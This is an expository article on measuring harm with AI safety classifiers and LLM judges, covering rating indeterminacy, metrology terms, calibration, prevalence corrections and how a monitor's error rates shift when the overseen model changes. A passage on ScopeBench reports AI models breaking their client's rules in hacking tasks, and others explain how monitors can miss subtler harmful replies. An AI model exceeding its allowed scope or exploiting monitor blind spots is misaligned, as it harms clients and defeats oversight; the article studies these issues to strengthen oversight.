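Suppose that, for the faulty recipe, 20% of raters accept only "harmful", 30% accept only "harmless" and 50% accept both, and that nobody makes a mistake. Raters who accept both give the benefit of the doubt and tick "harmful" only one time in five. The share choosing "harmful" is then 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 30%, so the gold label is "harmless". Suppose also that an LLM judge has exactly the same response sets but ticks "harmful" four times in five when it accepts both. It chooses "harmful" with probability 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.8 = 60%. The validation counts the judge's usual answer as an error, although the judge and the raters find the same answers acceptable.

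The forced choices aren't enough to determine what happened, because a 30% share for "harmful" would also arise if 30% of raters accepted only "harmful" and nobody accepted both. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without slips, the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the form has an option for every possible set. Adding "maybe" to a yes/no form can meet this requirement if raters are told to tick it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

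An earlier version of the paper used simulated raters and judges to measure how much this matters. For 30% of items, the decision to block or allow based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population's ratings. A complete form with one rating per item worked as well for selecting judges as an incomplete form with three. More surprisingly, careless raters did less damage than the forced choice, even when they made slips 30% of the time. Slips distort the human labels used to score all the judges, so they seldom change which judge ranks highest. Judge models differ in how they resolve doubt, however, and those differences can change the ranking.

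The same version includes a case study on Civil Comments, a public set of online comments rated for toxicity by people. The data combine "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody knows how many raters in that combined group would also have accepted "toxic". Guerdan and colleagues tried several values for that share. They labeled a comment toxic if at least half of raters would accept "toxic", then measured how often each judge's decision to allow or suppress the comment matched the label. With the share at zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. At 40%, Sonnet matched on 42% and Mistral Small on all of them, probably because nearly every comment now counted as toxic and Mistral Small flagged nearly everything. Which judge matches more often therefore depends on the share assumed.

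In the final paper, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected through validation with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. A team that wants its judge to reproduce forced majority votes would have less reason to worry about this gap.

Response sets alone also don't determine what an operator should do. Someone has to decide what share of raters must find "harmful" reasonable before the system blocks a reply, and Guerdan and colleagues treat that threshold as a policy choice. Some disagreement is indefensible. A reviewer who thinks the faulty recipe would explode is wrong about chemistry, and rewording the rubric would not make that rating correct.

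### Labels that stand for a different property

Even if the company has defined "harmful" precisely and its reviewers all agree, its labels may record something other than what it wants to know. Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the property as decision makers define it and the stand-in that the labels provide. The pneumonia records had this bias because they reflected unequal treatment.

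Tal distinguishes this bias from two more familiar faults. If a reviewer clicks the wrong button, the data contain an acquisition error. If a reviewer who knows no chemistry passes a working recipe as nonsense, the label is biased. Expert chemists and careful data entry would prevent both, so the labels would correctly record whether each recipe works. But the company wants to know whether sending the reply makes an attack more likely than withholding it, and no label on the reply records that. For example, a user who already had the recipe from a library would gain nothing from a second copy.

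In one of Tal's medical examples, even the most trusted labels have this problem. Developers of software that detects skin cancer use biopsy results as labels. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage, so early cancers in Black patients may be missing from the data even if each biopsy is reliable. The doctors using the software want the diagnosis that a patient would receive if the diagnostic process worked equally well for everyone.

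Collecting more data from the same hospitals would not expose the bias, because the process that causes it continues unchanged. Changing the labels or the measure of fit would not expose it either. Tal compares the bias to a systematic error in an instrument. To find it, someone who knows the field has to state what should stay equal in the imagined comparison, and then test hypotheses about how the real situation differs.

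Tal considers the objection that machine learning was never meant to predict imaginary situations, and that a model is accurate if it matches reliable labels from the population where people use it. His answer is that even ideal labels are only stand-ins for the target. This seems right for harm, but less important for the engineer's question. Whether the model tried to comply is a fact about the reply, and a reviewer can label it almost directly. A developer could reasonably choose attempted compliance as the property to detect for this reason, as long as nobody later reads the results as a forecast of injuries. (With deception, by contrast, even the ideal labels are hard to obtain.)

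### Categories in the new vocabulary

A classifier returns a category even when the property is well defined and the labels are suitable, and metrologists disagree about whether finding a category is measurement. In its 2026 draft, ISO/IEC distinguishes properties by the comparisons they allow. Lengths have ratios, so one rod can be twice as long as another. Ordinal properties, such as the stages of a cancer, have an order but no meaningful differences. Nominal properties, such as blood groups, can only be the same or different. The draft keeps the existing definition of measurement, which covers quantities, and still counts ordinal properties as quantities.

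One chapter covers nominal properties. Many of its 20 entries are counterparts of measurement terms, such as examination uncertainty, examination calibration and examination traceability. The property that someone intends to examine is called the examinand. Most of the material comes from a vocabulary for clinical laboratories, which routinely identify nominal properties such as blood group. According to the JCGM's January 2026 minutes, the working group kept the clinical vocabulary's definition of examination uncertainty because the dispute over measurement uncertainty was unresolved.

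In *Toward a harmonized treatment of nominal properties in metrology*, Mari explains why classifying something by a nominal property, such as blood group, parallels measuring it. Measurement is traditionally an experimental process that gives publicly trustworthy, quantitative information. Mari treats these features as independent and argues that nearly everything remains without the quantitative one, including counterparts of traceability and uncertainty. Finding a blood group involves comparing a sample with a reference set of groups, much as measuring a length involves comparing it with a unit. Mari sees constructing that reference set as the only fundamental difference.

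The member organisations could not agree on what to call this work. JCGM (2023) compiles the comments on an earlier draft, with replies from its working group. One commenter pointed out that chemists and biologists already speak of qualitative measurement and that "examination" would only confuse them. Another wanted to widen "quantity" to include properties that can only be the same or different, which would make the new chapter unnecessary. The working group replied that this would contradict a century of tradition and treat "quantity" as if it meant "property".

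PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, argued that nominal properties have nothing to do with quantities, so examining them is not directly part of metrology and does not justify a whole chapter. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, liked the idea of including some essential terms but complained that the draft invented others that nobody used. When asked whether measurement should cover nominal properties, the working group called this a strategic question and said it and JCGM had settled on a separate chapter.

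The disagreement goes back to at least 2018, when JCGM left any broadening of "measurement" to a future revision so that its working group could first try to build a consensus. Usage also varies between national institutes. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, note that some publications from NIST and from New Zealand's measurement laboratory favour using "measurement" for categories too. Most of these objections concern terminology and the proper scope of metrology, and give little reason to think that a careful examination is less trustworthy than a measurement.

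### Putting an uncertainty on a category

A standard deviation makes no sense for blood groups, because there is no distance between A and O. Bilson and colleagues at Britain's National Physical Laboratory propose giving a probability for every category instead. Together, these probabilities express the uncertainty, much as a distribution of possible temperatures does for a temperature measurement.

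Say a classifier sorts replies into "weapons", "fraud" and "other", and returns these probabilities for replies A and B:

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fraud | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Other | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Wilcox's variation ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Information entropy | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Coefficient of nominal variation | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The classifier assigns both replies to "weapons" with a confidence of 0.50, which is the probability of the most likely category. Complete confidence is 1 but should mean an uncertainty of 0, so confidence can't be used directly as a measure of uncertainty. Bilson and colleagues require an uncertainty measure to be 0 when one category has all the probability and largest when every category is equally likely. They scale each measure so that its maximum is 1.

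Wilcox's variation ratio uses only the largest probability, p_max. With K categories it is

1 − (K·p_max − 1)/(K − 1)

which here gives 1 − (3 × 0.50 − 1)/2 = 0.75 for both replies. Information entropy uses the whole list:

H = −Σ p_k log_K p_k

For reply A this is −(0.50 log₃ 0.50 + 0.02 log₃ 0.02 + 0.48 log₃ 0.48) = 0.71. The coefficient of nominal variation also uses the whole list, and shows how close the probabilities are to being equal:

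1 − √((K·Σ p_k² − 1)/(K − 1))

Reply B has higher entropy, meaning the classification is more uncertain, because the classifier has ruled out nothing for B but has almost ruled out fraud for A. This is true even though "weapons" is twice as likely as either alternative in B and barely more likely than "other" in A. Bilson and colleagues find the same pattern in an example with six categories, and none of the seven measures they compare is best for every purpose.

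An operator who wants to block both weapons and fraud needs the probability that the reply belongs to either category. This is 0.52 for A and 0.75 for B, so B is the clearer case for blocking, even though it is more uncertain as measured by entropy. The operator generally cannot recover these probabilities from a summary number, so Bilson and colleagues recommend passing on the whole list of probabilities whenever a later calculation depends on the category.

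They also show how to do that. Let μ_k be the mean of some later quantity if the reply belongs to category k, and σ_k its standard deviation. Then

mean = Σ p_k μ_k

variance = Σ p_k σ_k² + Σ p_k μ_k² − (Σ p_k μ_k)²

Suppose human review takes 30 ± 5 minutes (mean ± standard deviation) for weapons, 10 ± 3 for fraud and 2 ± 1 for other replies. The expected time for reply A is 0.50 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.48 × 2, or about 16 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 14. About 94% of the variance comes from not knowing the category, so timing the reviewers more carefully would hardly improve the estimate.

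All this assumes that the classifier's outputs really are probabilities. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty that such probabilities should reflect: errors in the training data, inputs with too little information to determine the category, the choice of model, the fitted parameters, and errors in the new input. For a safety classifier, missing information may be the hardest to reduce, because a chemistry teacher and an attacker can send the same words.

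Their own tests show how hard it is to include everything. In one, they classified satellite images of part of Scotland as forest, cropland, grassland or settlement. The model got 1.2% of pixels wrong in the year it was trained on and 5.7% the following year. They also scored its probabilities on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing how common each category is. The score worsened from 0.08 to 0.57, although the classifier's stated uncertainties remained low. Even these results may overstate the classifier's performance, since the researchers kept only pixels whose category had stayed the same for years and that another classifier had given a probability above 95%. A second test, which used a light sensor worn on the skin to detect an irregular heartbeat, had an error rate of 21% and a score of 0.87. Its method left out uncertainty about the choice of model.

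The five sources do not include definitional uncertainty. The framework assumes that the categories are well defined and that exactly one is correct, which is reasonable for categories such as forest and cropland. The second assumption fails under rating indeterminacy, where a rater can accept more than one category as correct. If 90% of raters accept "weapons" for a reply and 40% accept "other", the shares total 130% because some raters accept both. Probabilities that must sum to 1 cannot represent these shares. A classifier trained on forced choices would still return such probabilities, and a score of 0.50 for "weapons" could reflect doubt about the facts, the definition, or both.

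### What a classifier can claim

Under the draft vocabulary, a safety classifier that returns unordered categories can produce an examination result but not a measurement result. To claim an examination result, its developer has to name the examinand (the property the classifier is meant to detect), follow a set procedure, and give reasons for attributing the category to the reply. Reporting an uncertainty of the kind Bilson and colleagues propose would let users judge how far to rely on the result.

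A classifier score such as "harmful: 0.93" is at best the probability that the reply belongs in the harmful category, not an amount of harm. A reply that scores 0.93 need not be more harmful than one that scores 0.60, because a mildly rude message can be a very clear case of a minor offence. This is easy to miss because a threshold turns the score into a verdict, and laboratories use thresholds too. But a laboratory that declares water unfit because it contains too much mercury has measured the mercury first, whereas nobody has measured an amount of harm before applying the classifier's threshold.

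The company can still measure some things with its classifier. The draft treats counts as quantities, so "the classifier flagged 400 of 1,000 replies" can be a measurement result. Saying that 400 of the 1,000 replies were harmful is a stronger claim, which depends on the uncertainty of every verdict and on what "harmful" means.

A developer could also order the categories, for instance as "harmless", "mild" and "severe". The property would then be ordinal, and the word "measurement" could apply. The third edition of the vocabulary, for example, lists a patient's own rating of abdominal pain, from zero to five, as an ordinal quantity. But the order would need its own definition, and someone would have to decide whether a working recipe for a small bomb is worse than a detailed plan to defraud thousands of pensioners. The engineer and the security officer would also still be unsure which of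 their questions the scale answers. Reporting "attempted compliance: yes" instead of "harmful: yes" would help them more, even though it is only an examination result.

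## Two meanings of calibration

A developer who calls a safety classifier "well calibrated" usually means probability calibration: its scores behave like probabilities, so about 80% of the replies that score 0.8 are harmful. A metrologist would take the phrase to mean that somebody has compared the classifier's output with known reference values and can state the uncertainty of the results. Probability calibration is reasonable to want from a score like "harmful: 0.93", but a classifier can be worthless even if it is calibrated in this sense.

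### Perfect probabilities, no information

Suppose 10% of the replies in a company's traffic are harmful, and a classifier gives every reply a score of 0.10 without reading it. Its probability calibration is perfect, because exactly 10% of the replies that score 0.10 are harmful, but it gives harmful and harmless replies the same score.

A second classifier gives every harmful reply a score of 0.60 and every harmless one 0.40. Its probability calibration is poor, because all the replies at 0.60 are harmful and none of those at 0.40 are. But an operator who sets the threshold at 0.50 would still classify every reply correctly.

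Developers often grade such scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), where lower is better. The empty classifier gets 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09, and the one that separates the replies perfectly gets 0.4² = 0.16. So when harm is rare, even the Brier score can favour a classifier that doesn't distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones.

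A developer can repair the second classifier by converting 0.60 to 1 and 0.40 to 0, but no conversion helps the first, because its scores do not distinguish between items. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that a conversion in which higher scores stay higher leaves the ranking of the items unchanged. Good ranking is therefore no evidence of good probabilities, nor do good probabilities guarantee a useful ranking.

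Two common conversions are temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Temperature scaling turns a score into log-odds, divides by a constant T and turns the result back into a probability. With T = 2, a score of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1). This correction suits an overconfident classifier. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another. The developer chooses the constants for both methods to fit labelled examples.

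Machine-learning engineers call this recalibration, but it is closer to what metrologists call adjustment. JCGM's examples of *adjustment of a measuring system* include shifting an instrument's offset and changing its gain, and the two constants in Platt scaling do nearly the same thing. Like an adjusted thermometer, a rescaled classifier needs a new calibration. The developer needs fresh labels for this, because the labels used to set the constants are a poor test of the result. If the developer instead leaves the scores alone and publishes the conversion beside them, the conversion resembles the second step of a calibration but still lacks uncertainties.

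IUPAC defines a third sense, *examination calibration*, for nominal properties. It means giving a person or device the capacity to assign categories by having them examine standards first, as when someone identifies a bird after studying certified pictures and sounds. Training a classifier on labelled examples seems to fit this definition. Because the definition doesn't explicitly mention uncertainty, a developer could claim examination calibration without knowing any of the classifier's error rates.

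### The same score when harm is rarer

Probability calibration also depends on how common harm is. Suppose 10% of all replies are harmful, and 80% of the replies that a classifier scores at 0.8 are harmful. The odds that a reply is harmful are 1 to 9 before scoring and 4 to 1 after a score of 0.8, so the score multiplies the odds by 36. This means a harmful reply is 36 times as likely as a harmless one to get that score.

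Now suppose that only 1% of replies are harmful, and that harmful and harmless replies otherwise look as they did before. The starting odds are 1 to 99, and the score multiplies them by the same 36:

36 / (36 + 99) = 0.27

A reviewer who opens the replies that scored 0.8 would find about one in four harmful, instead of four in five. The error is larger if the developer checked the probabilities on a test set in which half the replies were harmful. A score of 0.8 on that set multiplies the odds of harm by only 4, so at a prevalence of 1%, about 4% of the replies with that score would be harmful.

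If only the prevalence changes, and the new prevalence is known, this calculation also gives the correction. In practice the replies change too. Afrin and Shihab tested how well a rescaling fitted on one kind of task works on another. Thirteen LLM judges, most of them small open models, read answers to questions from eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarisation, and gave a probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted the rescaling on one area and tried it on another, 1,176 times in all.

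The raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414 across the 448 main trials, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5. Platt scaling with constants from the old area made the probabilities worse in 34% of trials, compared with 9% for temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the new area.

The most obvious warning sign a team could watch for instead of collecting new labels is a change in how often the answers are correct, but measuring that change also requires labels. It also barely predicted failure. The correlation was 0.25, with an interval that included zero, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. These numbers come from weak judges and only 24 test questions per area, so a stronger judge may well do better. Afrin and Shihab also prove that, whatever the judge, no method can guarantee good probabilities on a new task from old labels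 and unlabelled new data alone, without an assumption about how the two tasks are related.

### From a flag rate to a true rate

Operators often care less about a single reply than about an aggregate, such as the share of last month's replies that were harmful. This share is a quantity, so it can be a measurand, and calibration in the metrologist's sense is useful here.

Let π be the true rate and f the flag rate, the share of replies that the classifier flags. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity (Sp) the share of harmless replies that it passes. Flags come from harmful replies that the classifier catches and from harmless ones that it gets wrong:

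f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives a straight line,

f = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

and solving for π gives

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of replies. The true rate is then 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. If the specificity is 0.90 instead, the true rate is 0.02/0.70, or 2.9%. For 10,000 replies, the two cases look like this:

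| | Specificity 0.95 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 747 | 229 |
| Harmless but flagged | 453 | 971 |
| Harmful but missed | 187 | 57 |
| True rate | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 19% |

The operator's dashboard shows 12% in both cases, but a five-point difference in specificity changes the amount of harm by a factor of three.

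Even in the better case, only about 62% of the flags are right. Anyone who opens a flagged reply should be quite unsure whether it is harmful, but the operator can be fairly sure that about 9% of all replies are. A judge's verdicts can therefore help measure a rate even though each one is doubtful. The correction does not help someone who bans users based on single flags.

The procedure has the two steps that JCGM requires of a calibration. Running the classifier on replies with known labels establishes how the flag rate depends on the true rate, and the formula then converts an observed flag rate into a measurement result. Whether those labels are a suitable reference is a separate question of traceability. The relation is a straight line, like that of the brewer's thermometer, with a slope of Se + Sp − 1 instead of 0.39 ohms per degree. This slope is Youden's index, a common summary of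 a test's quality. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless replies equally often. When the slope is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimated true rate.

### Cases where the correction does little, or fails

The raw flag rate is sometimes about right by luck, because false alarms and misses cancel. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the errors balance when the true rate is (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the judge's sensitivity and Sp is its specificity. When the true rate is below that value, the raw flag rate is too high, and when it is above, the raw flag rate is too low.

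*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in "skills", which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its detector flagged 26.1% of them, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2% on 200 hand-checked cases. Correcting for these error rates gives 26.5%. The correction is small because the rate is close to the balance point, which is about 25% for this detector. But in a collection where only 2% of skills were vulnerable, the same detector would flag about 7%.

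The harms that matter most to a safety team are usually rare, and when harms are rare, specificity matters most. If one reply in a thousand is harmful and the specificity is 0.99, the classifier raises about ten false alarms for each harmful reply. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) dealt with this problem when counting mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus in police crash reports. It applied the correction only within a subset of hits, where apparent prevalence was about a thousand times higher. A safety team could do the same with a simple first filter, but it would need a separate check on what the filter leaves out.

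The formula can also return a negative rate when the judge flags fewer items than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide which comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On hand-labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. If it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the paper set the corrected rate to zero. Such a zero is weak evidence that similar pairs are absent, because three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%. To allow for this uncertainty, the paper redrew the sensitivity and specificity at random 10,000 times when computing its intervals.

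A judge that flags nothing is harder to deal with. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure in agents that carry out transactions with customers over several turns. The judge raised no flags in one batch, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate. That is slightly too strong, because if the judge catches 20% of failures and flags none of 100 conversations, a true rate above about 15% is unlikely. But this bound assumes that the 20% applies to the failures in that batch, and a judge that cannot detect one kind of failure will not flag it however common it is.

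### What the labels are best used for

Since the sensitivity and specificity come from a limited number of labels, the corrected rate inherits their uncertainty. Lee and colleagues adapt a standard formula for its variance:

Var(π) = [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of replies the classifier has classified, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful replies. Suppose the operator has 10,000 classified replies and 150 labelled ones of each kind. The 95% margin of error on the 9.3% estimate is then about 4.4 percentage points either way. Roughly 93% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity, so classifying a million replies or labelling more harmful ones would hardly help. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing the labels between harmless and harmful replies. Here it gives about 236 harmless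 and 64 harmful ones, which lowers the margin to 3.7 points.

They tested the correction on simulated data with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except by coincidence at a few values. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate how often users preferred each of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The raw estimates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero.

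An operator with 300 labels may do better without the classifier. If people label 300 replies drawn at random and count the harmful ones, the margin is about 3.3 points, which is smaller than for either of the corrected figures. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with very many classified items and a sensitivity equal to the specificity, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can beat human labelling alone. Even at 0.9, it does so only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

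This result looks odd, because the corrected estimate uses 10,000 extra verdicts. The reason is that the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates. It ignores what a random sample of labels reveals directly about how common harm is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared it in January 2026 with estimators that use both kinds of information. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the judge's flag rate on the large set and subtracts the average amount by which the judge exceeded the human labels on the small set. A refinement, PPI++, starts from the human labels instead:

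π = (human rate, small set) + λ × (flag rate, large set − flag rate, small set)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and the analyst picks the value that gives the smallest variance. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. In the operator's case, λ is about 0.58, and the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes/no verdicts and large samples, no estimator of the usual kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. Maximum likelihood and an estimator from the theory of efficient influence functions are equally precise, plain PPI is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 labels per comparison and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, the 90% intervals from the three best methods were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average. Those from Rogan–Gladen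 were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a rate between 0 and 1. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) has since introduced a form of maximum likelihood that assumes limits on how bad the judge can be.

The older formula's one advantage is that it still works when the true rate changes. Suppose that next month the true rate falls from 9.3% to 2%, while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The classifier now flags 6.5% of replies. With last month's labels, Rogan–Gladen gives (0.065 − 0.05)/0.75 = 2%, which is correct. PPI++ gives about 6%, because it starts from the rate in last month's human labels. Lee and colleagues show that, among the estimators they compare, only Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased in general when prevalence changes between the labelled data and the new data. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice when the labels are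 old, while PPI++ is better when they are fresh.

All of this depends on the judge making the same kinds of mistakes as before. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and justify it by noting that people normally use the same judge and prompt throughout. But they also say that the length and style of a response could change the error rates, and a new model's responses may differ from the old one's in both length and style.

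### One judge, two models

Fiedler tested this assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (May 2026). Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic subjects. A judge model read the question and the reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. The benchmark's answer key showed whether it had. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest to test the corrections. A "positive" here is a correct answer, so sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

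In biology, with Mistral Large as the judge, the results were:

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.746 | 0.988 |
| Specificity | 0.348 | 0.395 |
| Quality index (Se + Sp − 1) | 0.094 | 0.382 |
| Share the judge accepted | 69.9% | 82.6% |
| Rate corrected with Qwen's labels | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |

The judge accepted nearly all of Qwen's correct answers but rejected a quarter of Gemma's. Its index of 0.094 for Gemma means that it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the 95% interval, from −0.056 to 0.247, includes zero, which would mean no ability to distinguish them. The difference between the two indices is very unlikely to be due to chance, since its interval, from −0.456 to −0.125, excludes zero.

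Gemma was actually 4.8 points better than Qwen, but according to the judge's raw verdicts it was 12.7 points worse. A team that had labels only for Qwen, and assumed that the judge treated both models alike, would have corrected this to 33.0 points worse, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. The correction would have increased the error and produced an interval that excludes the true difference.

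The algebra explains why. If two models share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels when we subtract one corrected rate from the other, and what remains is

difference in true rates = difference in raw rates / (Se + Sp − 1)

Dividing −12.7 by 0.382 gives about −33. A shared calibration enlarges the raw difference but cannot correct its sign, as long as the index is positive. The sign was wrong because the judge was harder on Gemma, a difference in treatment that the shared calibration assumes does not exist.

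Fiedler also derives the error that borrowed labels add to a single model's rate. With subscript A for the model under test and B for the one that supplied the labels, it is

[π_A × (Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − π_A) × (Sp_A − Sp_B)] / (Se_B + Sp_B − 1)

For Gemma in biology, this is about −46 points, which accounts for most of the estimate's 52-point error. The rest comes from noise in the estimated error rates.

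Labelling Gemma's answers separately removed the false confidence but did not make the comparison reliable. With separate error rates for each model, Rogan–Gladen gave a difference of −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ gave +14.9, which had the right sign but made Gemma's lead three times too large. A judge this poor provides little information for any estimator to use. Mistral Large was not unusual in this respect. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the indices were 0.181 and 0.528, and the shared correction again had the wrong sign.

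Biology was the worst of four subjects. In mathematics the judges were better, and chance could explain the difference between their indices for the two models. Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model, but the shared correction with Mistral Large put it 8.9 points behind, and the interval excluded zero. Similar indices are not enough to justify sharing a correction, especially when the models are nearly tied.

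In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 2.5 points ahead of Qwen, close to the true gap of 2.6, but only because its errors on the two models cancelled. It accepted 72% of Gemma's answers when only 33% were correct, and it overestimated Qwen's accuracy by about as much.

The experiment shows that a judge's error rates can differ this much between models even when the judge and prompt stay the same. It used small models and academic questions, and judging whether reasoning supports a hidden answer is harder than spotting many kinds of harmful reply, so it can't establish how often a safety monitor's error rates differ this much. Chen and colleagues saw hints of the same thing. The index for GPT-5.2 was 0.46 when Claude Opus 4 competed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it competed against Qwen3-235B, but with fewer than 50 labels for each pair, chance could account for much of that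 gap.

### After the overseen model changes

JCGM's definition of calibration begins with the words "under specified conditions". The model a monitor oversees should be one of those conditions. Suppose a company calibrates its monitor on one model and then releases a successor. The true rate of harmful replies stays at 9.3%, but the new model's harmful replies are subtler, so the monitor's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50 and the flag rate falls from 12% to 9.2%. Correcting the new flag rate with the old error rates gives an estimated true rate of 5.6%, and the company wrongly announces that harm has fallen by 40%.

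Nobody can detect the mistake from the flag rate alone, because a real improvement would lower the rate in the same way. Telling the two apart requires labels on the new model's replies. The old calibration remains usable if only prevalence has changed, but nobody can know that without checking the error rates again.

How much this matters depends on the size of the difference people want to detect. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 hacking tasks that they could complete only by breaking their client's rules. Every success was therefore proof of a violation, and an automatic check found successes in 4.4% to 32.2% of trials, depending on the model. A judge then read the unsuccessful attempts and found 331 more violations. The estimated violation rates ran from 13% to 66%.

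The researchers had compared the judge with human labels on 100 attempts. A later audit found that the judge had missed none of 36 violations but had raised some false alarms, so the violation rates are probably somewhat too high. With a judge this sensitive, error rates would have to differ greatly between two models to reverse a gap of 50 points, but a much smaller difference could reverse a gap of five. The automatic check also helps because its lower limit on the violation rate doesn't depend on the judge.

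Fiedler recommends reporting the sensitivity, specificity and index for every model in a comparison, with intervals, and the difference between the indices. A large difference is a reason to weaken the claim, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups of replies, such as short and long ones, and correcting each group before combining them. This would help when a new model differs only in writing longer replies, if length is what affects the judge.

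Checking a new model takes a lot of labeling. With 150 harmful replies from each model, an operator can barely distinguish a sensitivity of 0.80 from one of 0.70. If 9.3% of replies are harmful, finding 150 of them in a random sample means reading about 1,600. Taking them from the monitor's own flags would be much quicker, but the monitor caught every harmful reply in that set, so its measured sensitivity would be 100%.

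## Traceability and the labels at the end of the chain

The corrections in the previous section all depend on labels. If an operator says a classifier's false-alarm rate is 5%, they mean it flagged 5% of the replies that certain people had called harmless. If those people were wrong, the corrected rate is wrong too. A thermometer depends in the same way on the thermometer it was calibrated against, and metrologists use traceability to keep track of such dependence.

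### From a quantum effect to a customer's resistor

Manufacturers of insulating materials need meters that read very high resistances, and someone has to check those meters against resistors of known value. Giblin, Fletcher and Porter (2025), in *Discovery and rectification of an error in high resistance traceability at NPL*, describe how Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) provides the known values:

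1. A quantum Hall device, a semiconductor kept very cold in a strong magnetic field, has a resistance of about 12.9 kilohms, which depends only on constants of nature.
2. NPL compares this resistance with that of an ordinary resistor, compares that resistor with one 10 or 100 times larger, and continues up to 10 megohms (10 million ohms). The uncertainty of each ratio adds to the total.
3. NPL compares the 10-megohm resistor with the customer's, which has 100 or 1,000 megohms, and issues a certificate. After NPL improved its equipment in the early 2000s, it stated uncertainties of 0.4 parts per million (ppm) for the smaller size and 1.6 ppm for the larger, at about 95% coverage.
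4. The customer, usually an accredited calibration company, uses its resistor to calibrate other people's instruments. Its own stated uncertainty has to be larger. For 100 megohms, the lowest that any of these customers claimed was 1.5 ppm.

Each link leaves a record of the value, its uncertainty and the procedure. The third edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary also requires the date the reference was used, since a reference can drift.

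### A complete chain with a wrong link

From 2001 to 2015, NPL's values for 10-megohm and 100-megohm resistors were wrong by about 0.7 ppm. The circuit that compares two resistors includes wires and switches, whose resistance can affect the result. NPL had built in a voltmeter to correct for this, but its analysis software used the voltmeter's data incorrectly for these resistors. With 7 ohms of wiring in series with the 10-megohm resistor, the result was 0.7 ppm too low. For 100-megohm resistors, the error was larger than the uncertainty on the certificate.

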